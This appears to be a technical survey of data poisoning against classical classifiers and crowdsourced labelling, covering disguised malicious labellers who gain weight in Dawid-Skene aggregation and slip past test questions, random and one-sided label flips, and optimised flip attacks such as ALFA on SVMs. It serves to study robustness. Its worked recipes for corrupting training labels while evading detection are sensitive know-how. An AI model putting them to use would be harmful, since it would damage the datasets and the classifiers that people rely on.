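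Product was the easier dataset to attack, which Tahmasebian and colleagues attribute to its low redundancy. It also had less accuracy to lose, because a collector who ignored the crowd and marked every pair as different would be right about 88% of the time. In separate tests on synthetic data with 20% malicious contributors, raising the number of answers per record made the attack harder, but raising the number of records per contributor had no significant effect.

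The breakpoint fell when the attacker knew more. In an optimised attack, the malicious contributors see everyone else's answers, know the aggregation method, and choose the answers that overturn the most labels. Accuracy under this attack reached zero at a much lower malicious share for every method, and the differences between methods mostly disappeared. According to the study, this threat is probably unrealistic, because few attackers could see all the honest answers before submitting their own.

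The ranking of the methods also changed with the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the malicious contributors lied only about a chosen 20% of the Product pairs or 10% of the PosSent tweets, and answered everything else truthfully. Adding more malicious contributors raised the overall accuracy of the merged labels, because most of their answers were correct. On the targeted records, the Dawid-Skene model and a related Bayesian model did worst, although they had been among the more robust methods when the attackers lied about everything. Both give each contributor one set of ratings for all records, so the attackers' truthful answers raised their ratings and gave their lies more weight on the targeted records. The most robust methods against this attack were a neural network and a version of majority voting that penalizes contributors over disputed records.

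A collector who checked only overall accuracy would have seen the second attack as an improvement. As the attackers falsely labeled a larger share of the records, the Dawid-Skene model began to recover, because this made the attackers easier to identify.

### Disguised contributors and test questions

Miao and colleagues' attack automates this kind of disguise. It searches for the malicious answers that maximize the number of merged labels changed plus the reliability ratings that the Dawid-Skene model gives the malicious contributors. The second term makes them agree with the crowd wherever they cannot change the merged label. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018), the group's companion paper on sensor data, gives an example. If honest contributors favour one answer by 100 votes to 2, a few attackers cannot overturn it, and voting against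 it only lowers their weight on other records.

Malicious contributors can gain influence by answering most records truthfully. Suppose they tell the truth on 90% of their records and lie on the rest, while honest contributors are right 80% of the time. The Dawid-Skene weights are 2.20 for each malicious contributor and 1.39 for each honest one. On a record with three honest answers and two lies, the lies therefore win by 4.39 to 4.16. Each success also improves the attackers' ratings, because the model rates contributors against its own merged labels, which now include the lie. However, this strategy limits the attacker to corrupting the small part of the dataset where the lies fall.

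Malicious contributors benefit from answering truthfully some of the time only when the aggregation method estimates reliability. Under a majority vote, every truthful answer helps the collector. Tahmasebian and colleagues varied how often malicious contributors behaved honestly and found that accuracy under majority voting rose with honesty. Against the more robust methods, a little honesty made the attack stronger, up to an optimum that differed between methods and datasets. Beyond 70% honest behaviour, accuracy rose steadily for every method. These contributors chose at random when to lie, which wastes much of the credibility they build up.

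Numerical answers can be even more vulnerable, since a few extreme values can shift an average even when the same number of votes would not overturn a majority. Fang and colleagues attacked a sentiment dataset that asks for scores between −100 and 100. With 10% of the workers malicious, they raised the average error of the merged scores to 93.69, nearly half the width of the scale. The aggregation method, CRH, is a weighted average that gives each worker a reliability weight of log(total distance of all workers from the merged values / that worker's own distance). This weight grows without limit as the worker's own distance approaches zero, so attackers gain weight when they pull the merged values toward their own answers.

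Many collectors also check contributors with test questions, which are records whose correct labels they already know. These catch crude attackers but are much weaker against disguised ones. Suppose a collector mixes in ten test questions and removes anyone who gets fewer than seven right. This removes every contributor who always lies. It also removes 12% of honest contributors with 80% accuracy, but only 1% of disguised attackers who lie on a random tenth of the records.

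Chen and colleagues ran such a test with ten questions on four datasets, using an attack that chooses both which records to label and what to answer. They report that their malicious contributors looked more reliable than the honest ones on average. The malicious contributors scored higher on two datasets, with 87% and 91% against about 79% for the honest ones, and lower on the other two, with about 75% against 84%. The gap on those last two is noticeable, but 75% is still well within the range of ordinary human accuracy.

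### Five contributors with half the records each

Most of these attacks assume that the platform decides who labels what. If contributors can pick their own records, an attacker can add false labels only to records where the honest answers are split. Suppose each record has three honest answers, each correct with probability p = 0.8. The honest majority is right on 89.6% of records, but on 38.4% of all records it is right by only two to one, so two false labels overturn it. If the attacker adds two false labels to each of those records, they make up about 20% of all labels, and 48.8% of the merged labels are wrong. The same share of false labels scattered at random leaves 29.5% wrong. The attacker has to see the honest answers first, and the platform has to accept extra labels on the records the attacker picks.

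Chen and colleagues tested an attack built on this idea with five malicious contributors per dataset, or 2.8% to 6.2% of the crowd, but each of the five labelled half of all the records. On the product-matching dataset, called ER in their paper and Product in the earlier one, each malicious contributor labelled about 4,160 records, compared with an average of 142 for honest contributors. The share of labels in the table can be calculated from the number of malicious contributors and the size of each dataset.

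| Dataset | Honest labels per record | Malicious share of contributors | Malicious share of labels | Correct labels overturned, majority vote | Correct labels overturned, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp (order of events) | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| rte (textual inference) | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| sentiment | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11.3% | 14.1% |
| ER (product matching) | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 54.5% | 93.5% |

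The last two columns give the share of previously correct merged labels that became wrong under an attack tailored to each method. The 93.5% for ER is better read as the result of controlling 45% of the labels than as evidence that under 3% of a crowd can destroy a dataset. At 45%, the crude attacks also break the model. If all five attacking accounts chose the same record, they outnumbered its honest contributors by five to three. At the honest contributors' average pace, those five accounts would have supplied 2.8% of the labels.

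The results on the other three datasets are more worrying. With 11% to 20% of the labels, far below the breakpoint for always lying, the attacker overturned between a ninth and two fifths of the correct ones. Redundancy seems to have helped, since the sentiment dataset, with 20 honest labels per record, lost the smallest fraction of its correct labels. But the attacker also had the smallest share of labels there, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to redundancy.

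An attack built for one method may fail against another. On Temp, the attack tailored to majority voting overturned none of the Dawid-Skene model's correct labels, while the attack tailored to Dawid-Skene still overturned 22% of the majority vote's. An attacker who doesn't know the collector's method does better to plan for the more sophisticated one. Knowing the honest answers matters more. When the attackers could see them for only 30% of the records and labelled only those records, they overturned fewer than 2% of the correct labels on every dataset. (That test also used a different target, a weighted majority vote, and a single malicious contributor on ER.)

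### Two tests from 2026

Wullschleger and colleagues tested aggregation on Dopanim, a set of animal photographs of look-alike species that 20 people sorted into 15 classes, with about five labels per photograph. The researchers replaced all the labels from up to half of the contributors with random ones. Every method tolerated a few such contributors, and the advantage of reliability weighting over majority voting grew with their number. The Dawid-Skene model did better than the researchers' own models when few contributors had random labels and worse when many did.

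Random answers are a mild attack, although the study calls the contributors who give them adversarial. Such answers do less harm with 15 classes than with two because, when independent, they rarely agree on the same wrong species and so seldom outvote even two honest contributors who agree. The tolerance of 50% random contributors on Dopanim is therefore consistent with a breakdown at around 40% when contributors coordinate their lies.

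The other test measures how the wrong labels affect a shallow classifier. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated a crowd of twelve: five experts who were right 85% to 97% of the time, five mediocre contributors at 58% to 72%, and two adversarial ones at 35% to 50%. The adversarial share is 16.7%, although contributors with that accuracy resemble careless guessers more than determined liars. With three labels per record, a majority vote got 18.8% of records wrong, compared with 14.6% when two more mediocre contributors replaced the adversarial pair. The voting formula suggests that about 28% would have been wrong if the pair had always lied. Under the Dawid-Skene model, the adversarial pair raised the error only from 11.3% to 11.8%.

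Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler weighting rule taken from a production system. Each contributor starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the merged label and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. With three labels per record, the rule did no better than a plain vote. Each contributor supplied a third of the merged label they were judged against, and that label was wrong on about a fifth of the records, so even the adversarial pair rose to a typical weight of 1.9. With seven labels per record, their weight fell to 0.4. Having fewer labels per record therefore weakens both the vote and the evidence about who is reliable.

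### From wrong labels to a worse classifier

The aggregation studies by Tahmasebian, Chen and their colleagues measure how many merged labels are wrong. A classifier trained on those labels may be much more or much less accurate than one would expect from that number.

Beskorovainyi trained logistic regression on labels merged from the same mix of contributors and tested it on correct labels. The classifier decided whether a short product name, such as one on a receipt, belonged to a given category. One version used short runs of characters as features and the other used whole words. The table shows the fall in F1, a score which drops with both missed positives and false alarms, next to the label errors from the aggregation simulation.

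| Labels per record | Aggregation | Wrong merged labels | F1 lost, character features | F1 lost, word features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority vote | 18.8% | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | Dawid-Skene | 11.8% | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | Majority vote | 12.7% | 2.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | Dawid-Skene | 5.6% | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 7 | Majority vote | 9.0% | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
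| 7 | Dawid-Skene | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

The classifier lost at most 4.1 points when nearly a fifth of the merged labels were wrong, well short of the ten-point threshold for material loss (which strictly applies to accuracy). The adversarial pair caused only part of that loss, because the mediocre contributors also made many mistakes. The size of the pair's share is unknown, since the study trained no classifier on labels from a crowd without them.

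The product names were also synthetic and easy to sort, with F1 scores of 0.997 and 0.966 on correct labels. More importantly, the simulated contributors made mistakes at random, regardless of the product name. Random errors partly cancel out when a linear model adds up the evidence for each feature. A disguised attacker whose labels win only on chosen records could leave fewer wrong labels, but they would all push the classifier in the same direction, with little to offset them.

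## Random label flips and how each learner responds

How much harm wrong labels do depends partly on whether they form a pattern, and random flips don't. A learner that averages over many records can cancel out most of the flips, while one that relies on a few records at a time repeats them in its predictions. In published experiments, flipping 5% of the labels at random has reduced accuracy by between 0.5 and 21 percentage points.

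### The limit with unlimited data

Imagine a classifier with unlimited data, which gives each input the label it has seen most often on identical inputs. Suppose an attacker flips a fraction η of all labels at random in a two-class task. If a certain kind of email is truly spam with probability p, its records now carry the spam label with probability

η + (1 − 2η)p

If a point's label is positive with probability p before any flips, and each label is flipped independently with probability η, the observed label is positive with probability (1 − η)p + η(1 − p). This is above 1/2 exactly when p is, as long as η is below 1/2. Random flips below this rate narrow the gap between the two labels' probabilities without changing which label is more likely, so the best decision stays the same.

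The limit is higher with more than two classes, because the flipped labels are spread across several wrong classes. If there are K classes and the attacker changes a fraction η of the labels to random wrong ones, the true label keeps a share of 1 − η and each wrong label gets η/(K − 1). The true label stays the most common until η reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 85.7% for seven classes and 90% for ten.

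Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that a learner with finite data can learn at flip rates close to the two-class limit. Their learner picks, from a list of candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest records. If a fraction η of labels is flipped, a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of inputs disagrees with the flipped data at a rate of η + d(1 − 2η). With 20% of labels flipped, the perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the records, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 26%. The gap between them is six percentage points, down from ten without flips, so the learner needs more records to tell them apart reliably. In their bound, the number needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with unflipped data, the learner needs 2.8 times as many records at 20% flips, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

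Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible, even for very simple kinds of rule. Practical learners instead minimise something easier, such as the logistic penalty, or build a tree one split at a time. The 50% guarantee doesn't apply to these methods.

### Flips in one direction

The limit also falls if the attacker flips only one class. Take inputs that truly belong to that class with probability h, and suppose the attacker flips a fraction ρ of the class's labels. The class keeps a share h(1 − ρ) of the labels on those inputs, which drops to one half when

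ρ = 1 − 1/(2h)

For h = 0.6, that is 16.7%. If the class makes up half the dataset, the attacker has corrupted only 8.3% of all records. For h = 0.9 the figure is 44.4%, and for inputs with no ambiguity it is 50%. (The formula matches the breakpoint of a majority vote, with natural ambiguity in the place of honest mistakes.)

The first decisions to change also add the least error. Where h is 0.6, the best possible classifier is right 60% of the time, and the changed decision is right 40% of the time. One-sided flips therefore start changing decisions long before they substantially reduce accuracy, unless much of the dataset is ambiguous.

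Angluin and Laird give an example of uneven noise with two kinds of input, one making up 10% of the data and the other 90%. Flipping 60% of the labels on the rare kind and 48% on the common kind flips 49.2% of all labels, which is under half, yet the rule that best fits the data gets the rare kind wrong. An attacker who flipped 60% of the rare kind's labels and no others would have the same effect while controlling only 6% of all records, though the errors would affect only a tenth of the inputs.

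### Nearest neighbours

Real learners seldom see many records identical to a new input, so they pool records that are merely similar. Nearest neighbours is the easiest case to calculate because the size of the pool is an explicit setting. In a region where every true label is the same and 20% of the stored labels are wrong, a classifier that copies the single nearest record errs 20% of the time. With five neighbours, at least three must carry wrong labels to win the vote:

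10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

With fifteen neighbours the error is 0.4%.

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) trained six learners on four two-class datasets used to detect network attacks, flipping the labels of 5% to 25% of the records at random. On one of the datasets, CTU-13, flipping 25% of the labels reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 97.8% to 72.0% when it used three neighbours, and from 96.6% to 87.5% when it used fifteen. The fifteen-neighbour classifier was therefore about one point less accurate on clean data but over fifteen points more accurate on the poisoned data.

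All of these losses are larger than the calculation predicts. The table compares the measured losses on CTU-13 with the share of predictions that wrong labels should determine in a pure region.

| Neighbours | Expected with 25% wrong labels | Expected with 34% wrong labels | Measured at the stated 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 26.8% | 25.8 points |
| 5 | 10.4% | 22.0% | 21.4 points |
| 15 | 1.7% | 9.8% | 9.0 points |

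Inputs near the boundary between classes would add some errors, but a classifier that starts at 97% has few such inputs. The measurements look much more like the result of flipping a third of the labels, as do those on CIC-IDS-2017, which has nearly 700,000 records. At the stated 10% level, by contrast, the loss with three neighbours on CTU-13 was 2.7 points, almost exactly the 2.8 expected.

One possible explanation is that the flips accumulated. The published pseudocode doesn't clear the poisoned set between levels, and flipping 10%, then 15%, then 25% of the same dataset at random would leave 36% of the labels wrong rather than 50%, because some records flip back. This is a guess from the numbers, but if it is right, the true breakpoints are higher than stated.

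### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree grown until its leaves are pure responds to a wrong label much like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, because the mislabelled record can end up in its own leaf. Requiring each leaf to hold several records has the same effect as using more neighbours.

A decision tree can memorise most of the wrong labels in its training data. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) used 216,352 Windows files and flipped 10% and then 20% of the training labels in each class. At 20%, their decision tree agreed with 96.5% of its training labels. A tree that had learned only the true labels would have agreed with 80%, so this one had reproduced at least four fifths of the wrong ones. Aryal and colleagues nevertheless described trees and forests as more robust than other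 learners. On the test files, the tree's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 40.3% and the forest's from 83.7% to 72.8%.

Those test figures are a poor basis for estimating a breakpoint. Even before the attack, the tree was less accurate than labeling every file malware, which would score 65%. Logistic regression had only 54 features and over 180,000 training files, so it should have averaged out most random flips, yet its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.3% when 10% of the training labels were wrong. That is close to the 83.9% it would score if its predictions were unchanged and 10% of the *test* labels were flipped. Aryal and colleagues state that they did not alter the test data, and the match is looser at 20%, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

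A random forest's vote helps only if its trees make different mistakes. Each tree is trained on a random resample that contains any given record with a probability of about 63%. If every tree matched a new input to the nearest record in its sample, and the nearest record overall were mislabelled, the wrong label would still receive about 63% of the votes or more, and the forest would be no better than a single tree. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the random subset of features that a forest normally considers at each split, which makes different trees group the same input with different records.

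In the experiments that tested both, the forest lost less accuracy than the single tree. Paracha and colleagues report that flipping 15% of labels on UNSW-NB15, another of the network datasets, reduced accuracy by 15.0% for the tree and 8.5% for the forest. In Shahid and colleagues' phone-sensor experiment, flipping 5% of labels reduced accuracy by 21 points for the tree and 8 for the forest.

### Linear models and naive Bayes

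A linear model can memorise a wrong label only by changing weights that also affect other inputs, whereas a decision tree can store the label in a leaf and a nearest-neighbour model can confine it to a neighbourhood. The more features a linear model has per record, the more closely it can fit individual wrong labels. When records far outnumber features, the effects of random flips mostly cancel.

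Khan and Abusaqer's experiment is closer to the second case. They trained on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and tested on 2,000 clean images from each. With 784 pixels and ten classes, logistic regression fits up to 7,850 weights, nearly one per training image. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Learner | Dataset | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
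|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Linear SVM | MNIST | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Random forest | MNIST | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression | Fashion-MNIST | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Linear SVM | Fashion-MNIST | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Random forest | Fashion-MNIST | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, and with 2,000 test images each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 1 point. This noise is enough to explain why some accuracy losses shrink as the attack grows, and it makes the forest's losses hard to distinguish from zero. The gap between the forest and the linear models at 20% is too large to be due to chance.

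Naive Bayes averages out random label flips because it learns only from counts. The word in the SpamBayes example appears in 10 of 5,000 spam emails and 40 of 5,000 legitimate ones, which gives it a score of 0.2. If an attacker flips 20% of all labels at random, about 16 of the emails containing the word are labeled spam and 34 legitimate, so the score rises to 0.32. The word is now weaker evidence, but it still indicates legitimate email. Every word's score moves toward 0.5 in the same proportion, and none crosses it unless more than half the labels are wrong.

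This depends on the classes being of similar size. In a malware dataset with 8,054 files, one family has only 53. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels in every family and spreads the wrong labels evenly, the small family keeps about 48 of its own files and gains about 133 from other families. Naive Bayes would then learn that family's profile from a set of files in which nearly three quarters belong to other families. A learner that compares labels region by region is less affected, because 90% of the labels among the family's own files are still correct.

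Published measurements for naive Bayes under random flips are less helpful than this arithmetic. Paracha and colleagues tested Gaussian naive Bayes, which models each feature as a bell curve, and concluded that naive Bayes and the SVM were less affected when a dataset's features were symmetric. However, their tables list the same attack success numbers for both learners at all five flip levels on all four datasets. The paper also reports the same 35.1% fall in accuracy for both between the 20% and 25% levels on CIC-IDS-2017. Two such different learners are unlikely to agree that closely, so at least one set of results is probably a copying error.

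### Boosting

Among shallow learners, boosting has the worst reputation for handling wrong labels. AdaBoost, the best-known early version, gives a record with margin m a penalty of e^(−m). *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) compares this with LogitBoost, which uses the logistic penalty. For a mislabelled record with a margin of −5, the penalty is 148 in AdaBoost and 5.0 in LogitBoost. AdaBoost will therefore fit many correctly labelled records worse to reduce the penalty on one mislabelled record.

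The logistic penalty doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) proved that for any rate of random flips above zero, there is a dataset that a booster with this kind of penalty learns perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on the flipped ones. The result covers every smooth, convex penalty that falls to zero for records far on the right side. Convex here means that the penalty's slope never eases off as a record moves further onto the wrong side. Neither stopping the training early nor capping the size of the weights helps.

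The dataset has only four records, all of them positive, and each has two features:

- one record at (1, 0)
- two records at (0.05, −0.05)
- one record at (0.05, 0.25)

The rule "positive if the first feature is above zero" gets all four right. Now suppose the training set contains many copies of each record and an attacker flips 20% of the labels. A large weight on the first feature would put the flipped copies of (1, 0) far on the wrong side, at great cost, so the learner keeps that weight modest. The record at (0.05, 0.25) meanwhile pulls the second weight upward. With the logistic penalty, the total is lowest at weights of about 1.64 and 2.60. The two records at (0.05, −0.05) then score 0.05 × (1.64 − 2.60), or −0.05, and the classifier calls them negative. (A much lower flip rate has the same effect only if the three small records lie closer to zero. Adding a mirror-image negative for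 each record would stop the learner from escaping by means of a constant term.)

The learner in this example minimises the logistic penalty over two weights, so it is a plain logistic regression as well as a boosting algorithm. Long and Servedio restate the theorem for linear weight vectors in general in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021). Logistic regression is therefore not guaranteed to withstand even 1% random flips on every dataset.

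Researchers have since disputed what causes the failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that it comes from linear separators, the kind of model that Long and Servedio had the boosters build, rather than from the penalty or the boosting algorithm. In the four-record example, a model that could score each record separately would give all four a moderately positive score and make no mistakes. Consistent with this, Long and Servedio note in their original paper that boosters that build a branching structure instead of a weighted sum can provably tolerate random flips.

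On ordinary datasets the damage is much smaller than the theorem allows. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, tested boosting methods on eight common two-class datasets with 10% of the labels flipped at random. AdaBoost's error rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, averaging 3.9, and LogitBoost's by 1 to 5, averaging 3.2. AdaBoost's larger average increase fits Freund's explanation, but the gap is modest, and neither method reached material loss on any dataset. Their own method, which bounds each record's margin to limit its influence, lost about 1.8 points on average.

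Boosted trees did much worse in Shahid and colleagues' experiment, where XGBoost lost 13 points with 5% of labels flipped. So the penalty alone doesn't determine how much a booster loses.

### Malware families with most labels wrong

The highest breakpoint for random flips comes from a task with seven classes. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) sorted Windows malware into seven families by how often each type of machine instruction occurred in a file. They flipped 10% to 100% of the labels within each family, in steps of 10 percentage points. An SVM that started at about 96% accuracy was almost unaffected with 60% of labels flipped and only slightly worse at 70%, but its accuracy fell steeply beyond that.

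This is possible because, with seven classes, the true label remains the most common until 85.7% of each family's labels are flipped evenly among the other six. With 70% flipped, the true label has a 30% share, against 11.7% for each wrong one. At 80% the shares are 20% and 13.3%, and at 90% they are 10% and 15%. The SVM broke down slightly below the 85.7% limit, where any learner would fail. If the attacker had changed each family's flipped labels to a single wrong family, the true label would have lost its lead at 50%, so the same SVM would presumably have failed at a lower share of flipped labels.

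Bhargava and Stamp write in their introduction that they flipped labels in the test set, but in their methods section that they flipped them in the training data. The SVM's results fit only the second version, because a model with 96% accuracy on correct labels would score only about 40% if 60% of the test labels were wrong. Bhargava's 2024 master's project, *Robustness of Learning Models to Label Flipping Attacks*, appears to describe the same work and also refers to manipulated training data.

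The other shallow learners did less well. The random forest started at around 98% accuracy and declined almost in a straight line until about 60% of labels were flipped. Bhargava and Stamp call it the least robust model they tested. XGBoost and LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, were only slightly better. An older boosting method, the gradient boosting machine, held up nearly as well as the SVM. The difference may come from tree size, since common software gives the older method shallower trees by default, and these can't isolate single records as easily. However, the paper doesn't list the settings used. Gaussian naive Bayes was so inaccurate on clean data that its results under attack mean little.

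### Conflicting results for random forests

These experiments disagree about random forests more than about any other learner.

| Study | Classes | Forest's loss | Compared with other shallow learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | 10 | under 1 point at 20% flips | least affected of three |
| Paracha and colleagues | 2 | 8.5% at 15% flips | least affected of six, in their judgement |
| Shahid and colleagues | 6 | 8 points at 5%, 36 at 15% | less affected at 5% than a single tree or XGBoost |
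| Bhargava and Stamp | 7 | steady decline from the start | most affected |

The number of classes explains how the SVM could tolerate more than 50% flipped labels, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. More classes should make every learner safer, because the wrong labels are spread across more classes, yet the forest did best with two classes and with ten, and worst with seven.

Chance is also an unlikely cause. Khan and Abusaqer used a single seed, so the forest's exact loss is uncertain by about a point, but that can't make a steady decline look flat. Bhargava and Stamp found the decline across a series of flip levels, which one unlucky draw would not produce.

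The flipping procedures, as described, differ little. Khan and Abusaqer drew records from the whole dataset, while Bhargava and Stamp drew the same percentage from each class. Both spread the wrong labels across several classes. Bhargava and Stamp don't state this, but the SVM's accuracy could not otherwise have stayed level with more than 50% of labels flipped. A mistake in the procedure is harder to rule out. The forest's accuracy fell in a straight line, which would happen if the test labels were flipped too, but also if the forest had memorised its training labels.

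Tuning is the most promising explanation, and the tuning of the SVMs may matter more than that of the forests. Khan and Abusaqer's linear SVM was weak from the start, with 84% accuracy on digits, and had nearly as many weights as training images. Bhargava and Stamp's SVM reached 96% on clean data. An SVM has a setting that controls how closely it fits every training record, and a low value reduces the effect of isolated wrong labels. Changing this setting could make the SVM perform better than the forest instead of worse.

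The forests' settings also matter. Khan and Abusaqer used 100 trees on images with hundreds of informative pixels, so the trees can group the same input in many different ways. If a few instructions identify most malware families, the trees in Bhargava and Stamp's forest would resemble one another and repeat the same wrong labels. Training both forests with several minimum leaf sizes would test whether memorisation causes the decline. If it does, larger leaves should make the decline less steep.

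Differences in the data may explain the remaining variation in how learners respond. Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar (2022), in *Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms*, tested six learners on spam, botnet, malware and cancer datasets and concluded that a learner's behaviour under attack depends heavily on the type of dataset.

### Losses under random flips

The table lists the main results at the share where a learner first showed material loss, if the study reports one, and otherwise at the highest share with an available figure. The shares for Paracha and colleagues are as they stated them, and the losses for their tree and forest may be relative to the starting accuracy.

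| Learner | Study and dataset | Record share | Accuracy lost | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | Paracha and colleagues, CTU-13 | 15% | 10.7 points | Material loss, between 10% and 15% |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 15 | Paracha and colleagues, CTU-13 | 25% | 9.0 points | None |
| Decision tree | Shahid and colleagues, phone sensors | 5% | 21 points | Material loss, at or below 5% |
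| Decision tree | Paracha and colleagues, UNSW-NB15 | 15% | 15.0% | Material loss, at or below 15% |
| Random forest | Shahid and colleagues, phone sensors | 15% | 36 points | Material loss, between 5% and 15% |
| Random forest | Paracha and colleagues, UNSW-NB15 | 15% | 8.5% | None |
| Random forest | Khan and Abusaqer, MNIST | 20% | 0.8 points | None |
| Random forest | Bhargava and Stamp, malware families | up to 60% | Steady, nearly linear fall | Material loss, probably well below 60% |
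| Logistic regression | Khan and Abusaqer, MNIST | 20% | 7.1 points | None |
| Linear SVM | Khan and Abusaqer, Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 6.0 points | None |
| SVM | Bhargava and Stamp, malware families | 70% | Slight | None at 70%, steep fall above it |
| AdaBoost | Mazuelas and Álvarez, eight datasets | 10% | 2 to 6 points | None |
| LogitBoost | Mazuelas and Álvarez, eight datasets | 10% | 1 to 5 points | None |
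| XGBoost | Shahid and colleagues, phone sensors | 5% | 13 points | Material loss, at or below 5% |

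## Label flips chosen to do the most damage

Random flips do little harm to a linear model with plenty of data because they pull its boundary in different directions and mostly cancel out. An attacker who picks the records can make every flip pull the same way. Reducing an SVM to random guessing has typically taken 1.5 to 3 times as many random flips as chosen ones. For some SVMs with curved boundaries, flipping less than 10% of the labels was enough when the flips were chosen.

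### Two flips among ten records

Suppose a training set has five negative records at −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 and five positive records at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with a single feature. A linear classifier gives an input x the score wx + b and labels it positive if the score is above zero. Training uses least squares, which gives a record with margin m a penalty of (1 − m)². With correct labels, training gives w ≈ 0.27 and b = 0, so the boundary is at zero and every record is on the correct side.

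Now let an attacker flip two labels.

| Records flipped | New boundary | Original records misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.83 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 3.67 | 3 |

Averaged over all 45 possible pairs, two random flips move the boundary by 1.13, less than a third as far as the best pair. Most of the difference arises because the flips in 25 of the pairs fall on opposite sides of the boundary and leave it where it was. A pair on the same side moves it by 2.54 on average. The rest arises because training shifts the boundary further to accommodate a wrong label that is far from it. Under the clean classifier, a wrong label at 5 has a penalty of 5.6, compared with 1.6 for one at 1.

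An SVM's penalty also grows with a record's distance on the wrong side of the boundary. Flipping the labels at 4 and 5 makes a linear SVM set w to zero and classify all ten records as negative.

### Why attackers settle for approximate answers

With more records and features, the attacker faces two nested optimisation problems. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips the label of record i and 0 if not.

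- The attacker chooses z to maximise the loss of the classifier f_z on correctly labelled test data, with at most k of the zᵢ equal to 1.
- The learner, given that z, chooses f_z to minimise the penalty on the flipped training labels plus a term that keeps the weights small.

To score a set of flips, the attacker has to train a classifier. Each flip also moves the decision boundary, which changes how much damage the others do. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) describes an attempt to find the best set of 20 flips among 300 records by checking every combination. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and the researchers stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

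ALFA, a practical attack, looks for labels that fit the clean classifier badly but fit a classifier trained on them well. It alternates between two problems that standard software solves quickly. First it keeps the flips fixed and trains an SVM. Then it keeps that SVM fixed and moves the flips to records where a wrong label fits much better than it did under the clean classifier. During the search a record can be partly flipped, which makes the second problem easy. At the end, ALFA fully flips the records with the largest flipped fractions. This took about three seconds on 300 records.

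ALFA and similar heuristics may not find the most damaging label flips, so the share of labels they need to flip is an upper limit on the share a perfect attacker would need.

### Straight and curved boundaries

Xiao and his co-authors tested ALFA on ten public datasets, including census records, satellite images and vehicle sensor readings. They drew small training sets with equal numbers from two classes and counted how many labels an attacker had to flip before an SVM misclassified half of 800 test records. The test classes were also equal in size, so 50% error is no better than guessing. They tested a linear SVM and one with an RBF kernel, which scores an input by its similarity to individual training records and so can bend the boundary around small groups of them.

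The table shows the share of labels flipped at collapse with 300 training records, averaged over 60 repetitions. The ratio is the random share divided by the ALFA share.

| Dataset | Linear, random | Linear, ALFA | Ratio | RBF, random | RBF, ALFA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 44.5% | 29.9% | 1.5 | 36.1% | 14.1% | 2.6 |
| acoustic | 42.5% | 17.4% | 2.4 | 22.6% | 7.8% | 2.9 |
| connect-4 | 42.2% | 25.2% | 1.7 | 25.2% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
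| covtype | 36.9% | 21.7% | 1.7 | 11.6% | 3.9% | 3.0 |
| dna | 43.5% | 43.2% | 1.0 | 46.7% | 19.2% | 2.4 |
| gisette | 47.6% | 35.6% | 1.3 | 43.4% | 19.3% | 2.2 |
| ijcnn1 | 38.2% | 17.6% | 2.2 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 2.4 |
| letter | 41.5% | 19.1% | 2.2 | 35.3% | 11.9% | 3.0 |
| seismic | 41.3% | 28.1% | 1.5 | 29.3% | 9.6% | 3.1 |
| satimage | 46.4% | 22.3% | 2.1 | 43.4% | 23.3% | 1.9 |

The median ratio is 1.7 for the linear SVM and 2.7 for the RBF SVM. On the dna dataset, choosing which labels to flip gained almost nothing against the linear SVM.

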